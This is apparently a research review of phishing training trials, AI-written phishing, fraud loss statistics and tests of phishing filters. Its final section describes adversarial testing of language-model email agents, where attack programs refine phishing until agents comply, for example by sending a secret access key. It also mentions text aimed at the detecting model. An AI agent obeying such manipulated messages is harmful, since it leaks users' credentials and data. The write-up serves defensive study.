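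Interviews with 25 employees support the idea that lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Almost none of them had read the training page. Some had no time, and others closed it as soon as they realized they had failed a test. The few who had read it said they already knew the rules, although they had fallen for all three emails. One blamed the volume of email, saying "You just click: Next, next, next".

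The two trials' results may differ because of their timing. The first trial sent eight emails over 15 months, while the second sent three in six weeks. The effect of a reminder that keeps people alert for a few weeks would show up in the second trial but fade between emails in the first.

The same mechanism could explain much of the small gain at the hospital. The trained groups learned that they had clicked on a test email, while the control group saw only an error page. Since few people read the lessons, that knowledge was probably the main difference between the groups.

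### Pages that point out the tells

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyzes simulated phishing at an American university and compares training pages with different content. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so there are no untrained clickers to compare them with. The paper therefore estimates the combined effect of clicking and seeing the page on the chance of clicking on the next simulated email.

Clicking raised the chance of clicking again by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Most of the tendency to click again reflected lasting differences between people, which the analysis tried to remove. Even the lowest estimate is an increase, so there is no sign that the pages made clickers safer than before.

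The estimates differed by page, however. After a page with none of the features the researchers had coded, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. The rise was 1.3 points if the page used emotional framing, which explained why such emails work on people. If the page also urged people to report suspicious mail, the rise was 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pages that reproduced the email and annotated its warning signs did slightly worse than pages that did not, but annotating the fake website helped.

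These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the university did not assign pages at random. It used 17 emails, each with its own page. Fourteen of the pages annotated the email, so any estimate of the effect of annotation depends on a comparison with the other three. Pages with emotional framing appeared only after emails that played on curiosity, and people who fell for those emails were less likely to click again anyway.

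Clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 4.1 points when the two shared no persuasion tactics, and by 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. If the training page had taught people to recognise a tactic such as false urgency, they should have done better when the next email used it too. Some people may be vulnerable to a particular tactic, but the training evidently did not overcome that.

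People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were also slightly more likely to click next time than people who closed it within 10 seconds. The researchers suspect that a friendly page with no consequences makes clicking seem safe, much as Lain and colleagues' questionnaire suggested. But people who read the page may differ in other ways from people who don't. At the hospital, people who spent longer on a page of tips tended to click more later, while time spent on an interactive lesson had no clear link to later clicking.

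### Evidence in favour of training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a study that followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group throughout 2024. Staff each received up to ten simulated phishing emails, and anyone who did something unsafe had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

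This study compared results before and after training, with no untrained group. The companies used 31 different emails, which fooled between 0% and 36% of recipients, and the emails changed over the year. At the hospital, changing the email alone could move the click rate by nearly 30 points, so the choice of emails could explain a fall of about four points. Compulsory courses may work better than voluntary ones, but this study cannot show that they do.

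Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email did not fall for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. In Lain and colleagues' first trial, 69% of the people who clicked once never clicked again, although half the staff received no training. Most people who make an occasional mistake will not repeat it within a few emails, whether or not they are trained.

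New employees in the European study made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. This may not be evidence that training works, even though they had seen the fewest simulated emails. Every new employee had already passed a security test to gain access to company systems. Newcomers also know less about what ordinary mail at the company looks like, and that alone could make them easier to fool.

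Stronger support comes from research on teaching people to slow down and think about what a message is asking for. Jensen, Dinger and colleagues (2017), in *Training to Mitigate Phishing Attacks Using Mindfulness Techniques*, gave this training to some of 355 students and staff at an American university. Others got more training in the signs of phishing, about which all the participants already received regular advice. The Atlanta Fed's *Mindfulness and Phishing Resistance* (2021) describes the mindfulness approach as a process to follow rather than a set of rules.

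Ten days later the researchers sent everyone a phishing email, generic for some and customised for others. According to a white paper from the University of Dayton, 7.5% of the people who had learned to pause fell for it, compared with 11.8% of those trained only in the rules and about 24% of untrained people. With 355 participants, the difference between the two kinds of training probably comes to fewer than ten people, so the result is promising but needs confirming in a larger trial.

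The benefit was clearest among people who were confident they could detect phishing, paid little attention to their email habits, or saw little risk online. A list of warning signs might not help these people, because they think they already know the signs or do not stop to use them.

Laboratory studies mostly find that training works, at least for a while. Ho and colleagues review several in which trained volunteers scored higher on quizzes and sorted phishing from legitimate mail more accurately. But volunteers in a laboratory pay attention to the training. In one early study of a training game, they spent 15 minutes on the material, while half of the lessons at the hospital lasted ten seconds or less.

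The gains from training do not last. In several of the studies that Ho and colleagues review, volunteers were back at their starting level after four or five months, and in one the improvement disappeared within a month. Repeating the lessons may slow the loss. *Phish Me Once, Shame on You; Phish Me Twice, Shame on Me*, a field study of more than 8,000 employees, compared schedules for embedded training over eight months and found that employees retained the most when the gaps between lessons grew over time.

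Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. But organisations that invest in training probably invest in filters and security staff too, so the correlation is weak evidence that training itself prevents incidents.

### Whether people judge better or suspect more

People may click less after training because they have become better at telling phishing from legitimate mail (a higher *d′*), or only because they have become more suspicious of all mail. None of the workplace trials compared how trained and untrained staff treated legitimate mail, so the click rates are not enough to tell which happened.

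Lain and colleagues' warning email contained no information about phishing, so it could not have taught anyone a new sign to look for. It may still have improved the judgement of people who already knew the signs but rarely looked for them, by prompting them to look. Others may just have distrusted every link for a fortnight. Either response would have produced the figures in the table, so they do not show whether people's judgement improved.

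One experiment measured the two effects separately. *Learning Not to Take the Bait*, Nguyen's thesis on 453 undergraduates, compared lessons on rules with lessons on pausing and paying attention. Students sorted phishing from legitimate emails right after the lesson and ten weeks later, and received mock phishing emails after one week and after eight.

Students who had learned to pause were more cautious than those who had learned rules, but they were also better at telling phishing from legitimate mail, so the benefit did not come from caution alone. That ability faded at a similar rate in both groups. Some students also kept practising after they had mastered the material. The extra practice made them more cautious and less likely to fall for the mock phishing, but Nguyen reports no matching gain in telling the two kinds of mail apart.

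Research on fake images shows that training can improve people's judgement without making them much more suspicious, when the fakes still contain visible signs. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026), participants studied 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, which could easily have taught them to call everything fake. But their ability to tell real from fake (*d′*) rose by 0.36, while their threshold shifted towards suspicion by only 0.12, which may be chance. A teacher can point to visible errors in generated images, but an email as plain as the note from "Ruth" to Marta, the museum planner, has no such errors in its text.

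Making people more suspicious of email can be worthwhile when messages are easy to check, but an organisation can get much of that effect from reminders, so it has less reason to pay for lessons on the details of fraudulent emails.

### What weak training results say about vanishing tells

Most of the emails in these trials were ordinary phishing, so the trials do not show that phishing has become impossible to recognise. Lain and colleagues' trials imitated broad campaigns aimed at a whole company. The university's data predate fluent language models. The hospital's emails came from a vendor's library, and some of its lessons highlighted the warning signs in the email that the person had clicked. Training achieved little in the hospital trial even though the emails contained warning signs.

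People in the trials were busy, did not think of phishing, clicked, and closed the lesson. Better-written phishing does not cause any of this, so the results would probably have looked much the same if language models did not exist.

The trials weaken one reply to the argument about tells, that companies only need to make people take the lessons seriously. At the Swiss company, people who failed twice had to complete the training, and they then did no better than similar people who did not have to, though the comparison involved few people. Ho and colleagues also describe a programme at another American health system that required intensive training for staff who had failed five or more tests. Those staff still clicked more than their colleagues afterwards, but this is weak evidence because they could have improved a great deal and still clicked more than average.

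The hospital data weakly suggest that training helps less with harder emails. On the three that fooled the most people, about the traffic ticket, the dress code and the vacation policy, the trained groups' click rate was at most about 10% lower than the control group's in relative terms. On four of the seven easier emails, it was at least 25% lower. We would expect this if training helps mainly with emails that look wrong. But the trained groups did slightly worse than the control group on one of the easier emails, and with only ten emails the pattern could be accidental. An email can also fool many people because of its subject, even if it contains plenty of tells.

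There is much less evidence on training against tailored, AI-written phishing. In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a program that analyses a person's suspicious emails and picks lessons to match, including lessons on fake web addresses and AI-generated audio and video. They randomly divided 51 students into three groups and, after 30 minutes, gave them a 25-question quiz. Students who had used the program averaged 93%, compared with 85% for those who had used a commercial course and 82% for those with no training.

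The program and no-training groups, each with 15 to 18 people, differed by about three questions on a quiz they took immediately. The quiz measured knowledge about phishing, not how people handle a tailored message in their own inbox. This matters because Lain and colleagues interviewed people who knew the rules and had still fallen for every email.

A trial could test the argument directly by sending both ordinary and tailored phishing to trained and untrained staff and recording how they handled legitimate mail. If training reduced clicks on the ordinary emails but not on the tailored ones, a likely reason would be that the tailored emails lacked the signs staff had learned to look for. If it failed equally on both, as existing trials give some reason to expect, inattention would be the better explanation. The trial would need a separate group that received only reminders, because a reminder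 could reduce clicks on both kinds of phishing without teaching anyone to tell them from real mail.

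## Evidence from real attacks

Researchers or vendors wrote the phishing used in the experiments and training trials, and criminals may send something different. Claims about real attacks often combine three developments that need separate evidence: AI writes more of the phishing, more of it is tailored, and each message succeeds more often. Security firms' estimates of how much phishing AI writes vary widely. Counts of real mail show that most phishing is still generic. Success per message is the hardest to establish, because crime statistics count victims but not the people who ignored the same email.

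### How much phishing AI writes

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The 2025 edition put the share of malicious emails with AI-written text at about 10%, up from 5% two years earlier, according to DomainTools (2025), a firm that contributes data to the study. In *Inbox intelligence*, the security firm Group-IB quotes a much higher figure from Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, that about half of phishing emails in late 2025 contained AI-generated content. Kaseya, which sells IT software, called AI-generated phishing the "baseline" for 2025, as ITPro reported in *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*.

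Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since an email can contain AI-generated content without a model having written all of it. The firms also look at different mail, and they have to judge from the finished message, using programs that miss some AI-written emails and wrongly flag some human ones. A detector that recognises 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human ones would report 5% for a collection with no AI-written mail, 10% if the true share were about 7%, and 50% if the true share were 60%. A low estimate can therefore consist mostly of false alarms. A rise over two years is better evidence than either level, as long as the detector's error rates stayed the same.

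An AI developer can see some misuse of its models directly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the account holders had used Claude to develop malware. Between the first and second halves of that period, recorded uses for phishing fell by 8.6%, while requests for help listing the accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%.

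That fall is weak evidence that criminals are losing interest in AI-written phishing. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and 80% of them had used its programming tool, which isn't needed to write an email. A criminal who asks a chatbot for a polite reminder about an invoice looks like any other customer. Others may run open models on their own computers, where developers can't see what they do.

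Together, the estimates make it likely that AI writes a large and growing share of phishing, but the figure of "half" comes from one vendor's count.

### Kits that disguise machine writing

Some criminals buy the writing as part of a kit that may also include fake login pages and software for sending mail. In November 2026 the security company Varonis reported a kit priced at $6,000. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the kit tests messages against spam filters, rewrites the ones they block, and removes patterns typical of machine writing. If it works as Varonis describes, detectors will miss more AI-written phishing, and estimates of such phishing that rely on them will be too low. Removing these patterns affects readers less, because honest people also use AI to write email and its traces were never a good sign of fraud.

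Support from outside Varonis is partial. Abnormal AI, another security firm, examined a comparable kit that checks a draft for features likely to trigger a filter and suggests corrections. *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, October 2026) reports on a rented phishing service with a built-in AI studio. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes another. These accounts make it credible that such tools are on sale, but each concerns a different product, so none confirms how well the November kit works.

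Most of these firms also sell protection against what they describe. Varonis' *SpamGPT*, about an earlier kit that cost $5,000, recommends AI-powered email security and invites the reader to book a demonstration. Firms that sell such protection have little reason to report that a kit is useless.

A kit's growth can also sound larger than it is. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports a claim by the security firm Huntress about a service that rents for $600 to $1,500 and gives every victim a unique message. The figure in the title means that attacks rose almost fifteenfold in early 2026 compared with the previous year. Microsoft, which screens email for many organisations, also noticed EvilTokens in the first quarter of 2026, but described the technique it supports as emerging and not yet at the scale of the quarter's main trends. The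 two descriptions could both be true if the service started from almost nothing.

### Most fraudulent mail is still generic

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports the largest recent count, about 7.6 billion phishing emails detected between April and June 2026. A later edition reports about 7.3 billion for July to September, with a 41% increase from August to September.

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or information. Microsoft's breakdown of these attacks gives some evidence on tailoring. In each month of the second quarter, 87–92% of the opening messages were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3–8% asked outright for a transaction or document. Microsoft sorted the messages by what they asked for, so the figures do not show how many a language model wrote.

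A fraudster hardly needs AI to write a message like that. It has no link, attachment or spelling mistake, and a real manager might send the same five words, so the reader has only the sender's address and how unusual the contact is to go on. Writing less also removes most warning signs, though critics of training usually blame language models for their loss. The vague opener may help the fraudster in the way Herley described, by bringing replies from people who don't check.

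The count also covers only the first message. Once someone replies, fraudsters build up a conversation before asking for anything, and they could tailor that conversation to the victim, by hand or with a language model.

Microsoft describes two campaigns from June 2026 that relied on automation and needed little knowledge of the target. On 1 June one attacker reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. In some messages he posed as a sales executive and asked for a list of customers with unpaid invoices. In others he posed as the head of the company and asked for his salary to be paid into a new bank account. A script filled in the executives' names. The attacker wrote mostly to shared mailboxes such as "payroll", so he did not need to find out who worked there. The emails came from a Slovak domain with no connection to the companies, and replies went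 to addresses that imitated well-known mail providers.

Two weeks later, another attacker emailed more than 107,000 people at nearly 19,000 organisations. The sender's name and the subject line began with the name of the recipient's employer. But the address used a domain named after a poker shop, and one attachment's file name still contained a placeholder that the software should have replaced with a date. In both campaigns, the sender's address was a strong sign of phishing to anyone who looked at it.

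Generic campaigns were still running in the autumn. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) reported a campaign of about a million emails whose senders posed as chief executives.

Sceptics of the argument that phishing is losing its telltale signs reply that crude phishing persists because it is still profitable. The arithmetic supports them. Victims of business email compromise who complained to the FBI in 2025 had lost about $123,000 on average. If sending a message costs a hundredth of a cent, one such success pays for more than a billion messages, leaving aside the work of answering replies and moving the money.

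But that does not explain why criminals don't tailor their emails, which is almost as cheap. Czybik and colleagues paid about three cents for each email they tailored at Braunschweig, and in their trial tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. At that price, tailoring every message in the campaign of 1 June would have cost about $2,000. One reason may be that a shared payroll mailbox has no public information to tailor an email to. Another may be that criminals, like most businesses, are slow to change a method that works, in which case the share of generic emails should fall as phishing kits tailor emails for them.

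Microsoft's figures also cover only the mail it recognised as fraud. A single well-informed email to one finance clerk is harder to notice than a scripted campaign to 67,000 people, so the real share of tailored mail is probably higher than the figures imply. Most of the mail counted was generic, which is good evidence that tailored phishing has not replaced the older kind but poor evidence about the risk to someone an attacker has chosen.

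### Attacks that fitted the target

Proofpoint, which supplied the simulated phishing in the San Diego hospital trial, described such an attack at its 2026 conference. One attacker wrote to over 30 agents at a single estate agency, using a new account, listing and wording each time. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), the first messages asked ordinary questions, such as whether a house was still open for inspection. Each conversation ended with an invitation to join a video meeting.

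Estate agents routinely answer strangers, so an unexpected email about a listing is normal. Wash and colleagues found that 95% of the suspicious emails people recalled had been unexpected, but that clue did not help the agents. The emails came from real mailboxes and asked sensible questions. Signs of something odd appeared only later. In one conversation, the enquiry arrived at 2:58 in the morning and the invitation 13 minutes afterwards, claiming that the meeting needed the agent's "immediate attention". The link looked reputable but led to an unrelated site.

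The strongest evidence of phishing was spread across the 30 mailboxes. Different people asking about different houses had all made the same request, which would have seemed very strange to anyone who could read every thread. No agent could read them all, so training could not have taught them to spot the pattern.

Proofpoint draws the wider conclusion that phishing now shows fewer of the behavioural signs its industry's filters have relied on, such as awkward language, odd timing, or a request that does not fit the conversation. It says filters should check what the sender wants the recipient to do. The case supports part of this, since the wording and opening questions were unremarkable, but the timing and the request were odd. Proofpoint also infers that AI wrote the messages, on the grounds that a model can now do such work in seconds, but a patient person could have written 30 enquiries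 in an afternoon.

Independent evidence is mixed on Proofpoint's claim that the telltale signs of phishing are fading. The field experiments confirm that language models write fluent, relevant email. But the June campaigns that Microsoft reported still had plenty of patterns, including thousands of near-identical messages sent from one domain within hours. Proofpoint, which sells the kind of filter it recommends, is probably right about careful attackers but wrong if it means most attackers.

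The best-known fraud of this sort happened in early 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) after a video call in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were AI-generated fakes. The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted the head office in London, according to Communications of the ACM.

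The call followed an email. Hong Kong police told reporters at the time that the employee had suspected phishing because the email mentioned a secret transaction, but dropped the suspicion after seeing and hearing what seemed to be familiar colleagues on the call. If so, the employee noticed a warning sign in the message, as training recommends, and the attackers then used the call to provide reassurance. A check through a channel the attackers had not arranged exposed the fraud, but only after the money had gone.

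The warning signs that Communications of the ACM lists are mostly about the payments. There were many of them, they went to accounts the company had not used before, and nobody had discussed them in advance. It also guesses that the fake video may have had small glitches. Better software will make the advice to look for a strange blink useless, as it did the old advice to look for spelling mistakes.

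Criminals had exploited the same weakness in 2019, when they cloned the voice of the head of a British energy firm's German parent company. An executive at the British firm sent about $243,000 to a supposed supplier because he thought he recognised the voice on the phone. The request matched a deal the company was really working on, but the account was new.

The published cases leave out frauds that companies never discovered or kept quiet about, so these cases probably make tailored attacks look easier to expose than they are.

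### What the loss figures can and cannot show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the most detailed official figures. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI gives each complaint one category and adds a label if the complaint mentions AI.

| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints |
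|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | 803 (0.4%) | $10 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 (0.5%) | $30 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 (6.0%) | $632 million |
| All categories | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 (2.2%) | $893 million |

The label is based on what the complainant wrote, and the FBI did not test whether AI was involved. People can report a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video if they later work out what it was, but someone who paid a false invoice because the email was well written cannot know whether a model wrote it. The 135 complaints are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate, though some complainants may have blamed AI wrongly.

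The Hacker News article on Proofpoint cites the 22,000 complaints that mention AI and the $3 billion lost to business email compromise as evidence of the same trend. Only 135 complaints involve both AI and business email compromise. Most of the money lost in the AI complaints went to investment fraud, which often starts on social media or in a text message.

The FBI notes that investment fraud cost over $8 billion in total, of which $632 million was in complaints that mention AI. It takes the gap as proof that many victims did not realise AI was involved. Some surely did not, but the inference is doubtful because the gap would be the same if most of those frauds had used no AI.

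Many victims never complain to the FBI. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, about seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, again about seven times the FBI's figure. It seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same number, so its AI estimate has the same faults as the FBI's "AI-enabled" label.

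Figures from several years would help show whether messages have become more successful. Before 2025, the FBI did not record whether complaints involved AI, but it does give three years of figures on business email compromise for complainants aged 60 and over. These include complaints that people of that age filed for a company.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
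| 2023 | 3,080 | $382 million | $124,000 |
| 2024 | 3,300 | $385 million | $117,000 |
| 2025 | 4,566 | $568 million | $124,000 |

Older people's complaints about business email compromise rose by 38% in 2025, but their complaints of every kind rose by 37%, and the typical loss from business email compromise hardly changed. These figures are not evidence that better writing made this fraud more effective than other frauds. They don't rule it out either, because nobody knows how many messages these people received or whether they had become more willing to complain.

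Dividing the FBI's complaints by Microsoft's message counts would not solve the problem, because Microsoft counts messages its systems recognised, and most complaints presumably come from messages that got through.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations, meaning incidents in which data reached someone who should not have had it. The records came from nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. Attackers got in through phishing in 16% of the breaches, the same share as the year before. If AI-written email had become much more successful, that share should have risen, unless other methods grew just as fast. The use of software flaws did grow, to 31% of breaches, making it the most common way in.

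The steady 16% is the best evidence against a dramatic change, but it covers only breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. Verizon points out in the press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that these breaches predate the latest models.

Fraud is also moving to the telephone. Verizon separately counts breaches in which an attacker won someone's trust with a made-up scenario, often by voice, and these reached 6%. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft recorded nearly ten times as many malicious calls per week over Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, as in mid-2025. IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations found voice or text-message phishing in 17% of attacks and impersonation, such as a caller posing as the help desk, in 13%, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

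In its press release, Verizon attributes the shift to people becoming more savvy about email and adds that success on mobile phones "is up 40%". But in the report, 40% is how much higher the typical success rate was by voice or text than by email in simulated attacks, not a rise over time. The chart of results for these channels covers only 35 campaigns.

Another explanation that fits at least as well is that criminals are leaving email because other channels give the victim less evidence. Microsoft notes that Teams messages usually bypass the systems that screen email and look like messages from a colleague. A phone call has no spelling or link to check, and the listener has to decide while the caller waits. A course on the signs of a fraudulent email would not help on these channels, even if fraudulent emails still had all those signs.

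## Tests of software that screens messages

Software can find signs of fraud that people miss. For example, one program outscored people on office emails invented by Winokur and colleagues, but it had been trained on emails from the same collection. Filters do much worse on phishing that differs from their training examples, and they also do worse when they can see only a message's words.

### Evidence a filter can use

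A person usually judges an email by reading it, but a filter can use at least five kinds of evidence. The table uses invented details to show how each kind applies to the note about the loading bay that "Ruth" sent to Marta, the museum planner.

| Evidence | What a filter might notice | Does it survive a perfect imitation of the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Nothing unusual | No |
| Sender's identity and history | The address is not the museum's and has never written to anyone there | Yes, unless the attacker has taken over Ruth's account |
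| Links and infrastructure | Someone registered the linked site last week | Yes, but less so if the site sits on a reputable service |
| Recipient's past correspondence | Ruth normally sends schedules as calendar invitations | Yes, unless the attacker can read the old mail |
| Patterns across many inboxes | The same link reached forty other museums this morning | Yes, unless the attacker writes to one person only |

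Better writing changes only the text of a phishing email. *PhishSigma++* (2026) demonstrates this with a detector that uses an email's sender fields, route and links as well as its words. When the researchers altered the body of their test emails, the other features stayed the same. They did not test attackers who also forge sender fields or disguise links.

According to *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025), organisations typically filter mail with fixed rules, such as blocking unknown senders, known malicious attachments and listed words or web addresses, and attackers easily get round them.

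Most published tests use only the text of a message. Chen and colleagues' survey of phishing written by language models lists 18 defences, most of which read only the text. Some older public collections of email also no longer contain full links and sender details, as *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) points out, so a program tested on them cannot use that evidence. These tests are therefore a fair measure of how well phishing can still be detected from its wording, but they may underrate a filter that also uses other evidence, such as links and sender details.

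### A test from 2024 with no false alarms

The best-known result in favour of software comes from the study by Heiding and colleagues that also sent tailored phishing to volunteers. In the third quarter of 2024, they gave 381 emails to two language models and counted an email as flagged if the model gave it a suspicion score above 50%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones.

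| Emails | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged | GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing sent to the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written phishing for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on which model wrote it |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude flagged all 51 emails in the first row, which more than half of the volunteers had clicked on. The comparison favors Claude, because it was asked to rate suspicion while the volunteers were reading their mail. Still, the emails clearly contained signs that they were phishing. GPT-4o missed most of them, so a model that writes fluently is not necessarily good at detecting phishing.

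The score of 97.25% is a weaker guide to performance in a real inbox than it seems. Of the 363 phishing emails, 301 came from the researchers' own tool, which used the same instructions for all of them, so a model that recognised their style would catch them all. All ten of Claude's misses were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, the only ones written by criminals. Its 81% detection rate on those 53 is more relevant to everyday phishing, though some of them may have been in its training data.

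The legitimate emails are a bigger problem, because there were only 18, all from the researchers' own inboxes. A filter that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 18 emails. Because fraud is rare, a useful filter can wrongly flag only around 0.1% of legitimate mail or less. Showing that with reasonable confidence takes about 3,000 legitimate emails, with none wrongly flagged. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their test set cannot support claims about general email filtering.

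Claude often explained its suspicion by citing the sender's address or details about the sender in the email, which the volunteers had also distrusted. The result is therefore weak evidence that Claude could detect phishing from the wording alone, or that it would do as well against an attacker writing from a hijacked account.

In a smaller test, with 20 emails and five models, the models detected more phishing when the researchers asked how suspicious an email was than when they asked what its intention was. Detection by people also seems to depend on suspicion, since the experts Wash interviewed investigated well once they had thought of phishing. An organisation can ask a program how suspicious each email is, whereas no employee could keep asking that about every email. However, the question also led some models to flag more legitimate mail, and Mistral's flagged a lot of it.

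### Phishing unlike the training examples

Phishing detection software commonly had near-perfect test scores long before language models. Pajola and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on phishing detection and found that most relied on the same few collections of email. The messages are mostly from before 2010, and one offers the reader a holiday and a Pentium PC.

The researchers rebuilt the usual kinds of detector and tested each on collections of email it had not been trained on. They scored them with F1, which combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of flagged emails that really are phishing, and equals 1 when both are perfect. One program trained on a 2008 collection scored 0.99 on other emails from that collection and 0.12 on emails from another, apparently because it had learned features specific to the first collection and very little about phishing in general. GPT-4o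 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no special training, scored between 0.86 and 0.95 on seven of the eight collections and below 0.6 on the eighth, which may contain mislabelled emails.

Pajola and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German to employees of invented companies. Half were phishing and half were legitimate, so a detector could not tell them apart by recognising AI prose. Older types of detector trained on the classic email collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on the new emails.

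In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's spam filter, Proofpoint and the open-source filter SpamAssassin all did notably worse on phishing emails after a language model had reworded them. Detectors improved when the researchers added reworded emails to the training data, so part of the decline came from unfamiliarity with such emails, which a vendor can fix.

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, an update of their survey from 2026. They tested five detectors from universities and five from industry on recent public collections, without further training. They scored each detector from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on phishing written by language models than on phishing written by people. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The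 collections differed in more than authorship, so these drops do not isolate the effect of AI.

In one controlled comparison, researchers reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and detectors gave significantly different results for each. In another, they gave six language models the same instructions, and the results depended on which model had written the email. SecureNet caught 7% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while a detector that judges style caught 88%. Yet both scored about 0.20 overall, so the style-based detector must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

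The competing detector came from *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), where it reached 96% accuracy by counting features such as imperative verbs and first-person pronouns. In the later test, it scored between 0.15 and 0.23 across the six models. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use in choosing a filter unless the vendor also says where the test's phishing and legitimate emails came from.

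Chen and colleagues also looked at persuasion, such as appeals to authority or friendliness. Human-written phishing was more persuasive in style than human-written legitimate mail. This difference mostly disappeared in mail written by language models, because the models wrote legitimate emails persuasively too. The typical friendliness score rose by 0.70 in phishing and by 0.81 in legitimate mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) also finds that phishing written by language models is closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing is. The critics are therefore right that the wording of the two kinds of mail is converging, partly because of changes in what honest senders write.

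Text filters also rely on the cues that staff courses teach, so phishing without those cues is hard for programs and employees to catch for much the same reason. Chen and colleagues compared phishing emails that both SecureNet and the best industrial detector caught with those that only SecureNet caught. Urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the second group, and requests to log in were 17 to 34 points less common.

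### Attacks that adapt to the detector

A fixed test set cannot show what happens when an attacker learns from failure. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested this on email agents, which are language models that handle a user's inbox and can reply, click links or send information. Six models from 2026 resisted every phishing email from the old public collections. A program then repeatedly revised its emails based on each model's responses. Vulnerability rose sharply for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, but changed little for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

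The emails also worked on models that had not been used in revising them. Of nine other agents, four each set aside fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. An agent that replied with a question was counted as having missed the phishing, so the compliance rate is the clearer measure of danger.

Claude Sonnet 5 set aside every adapted email, whichever of the six models the attack had targeted. The emails therefore still differed from legitimate mail in some way, though most of the other models missed it. The difference may have been what the emails asked for. In one published example, a supposed colleague asks the reader to reply with a secret access key, which is an odd thing to request by email however naturally it is worded.

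Sonnet caught every phishing email, but its overall score implies that roughly a third of the emails it set aside were legitimate, although this includes harmless mail that it only archived. The batches were small, apparently with about a dozen phishing emails each. The agents also had no information about the recipient's past correspondence, so a real assistant might do better.

Requests framed as the next step in work already under way were the hardest to catch. When authority and urgency replaced that framing, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100% and Gemini's from 67% to 100%. These models had learned the classic warning signs well, but they had no way to know whether the work was really under way, whereas Marta would know this about her own exhibition.

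Other tests show that language models can be unreliable detectors. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 all exceeded 90% accuracy but were vulnerable to reworded emails, emails in several languages and text that targets the model itself. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), email agents failed more than 97% of the time under the worst valid set of standing instructions, so a model's usefulness as a filter can depend heavily on the instructions a company gives it.

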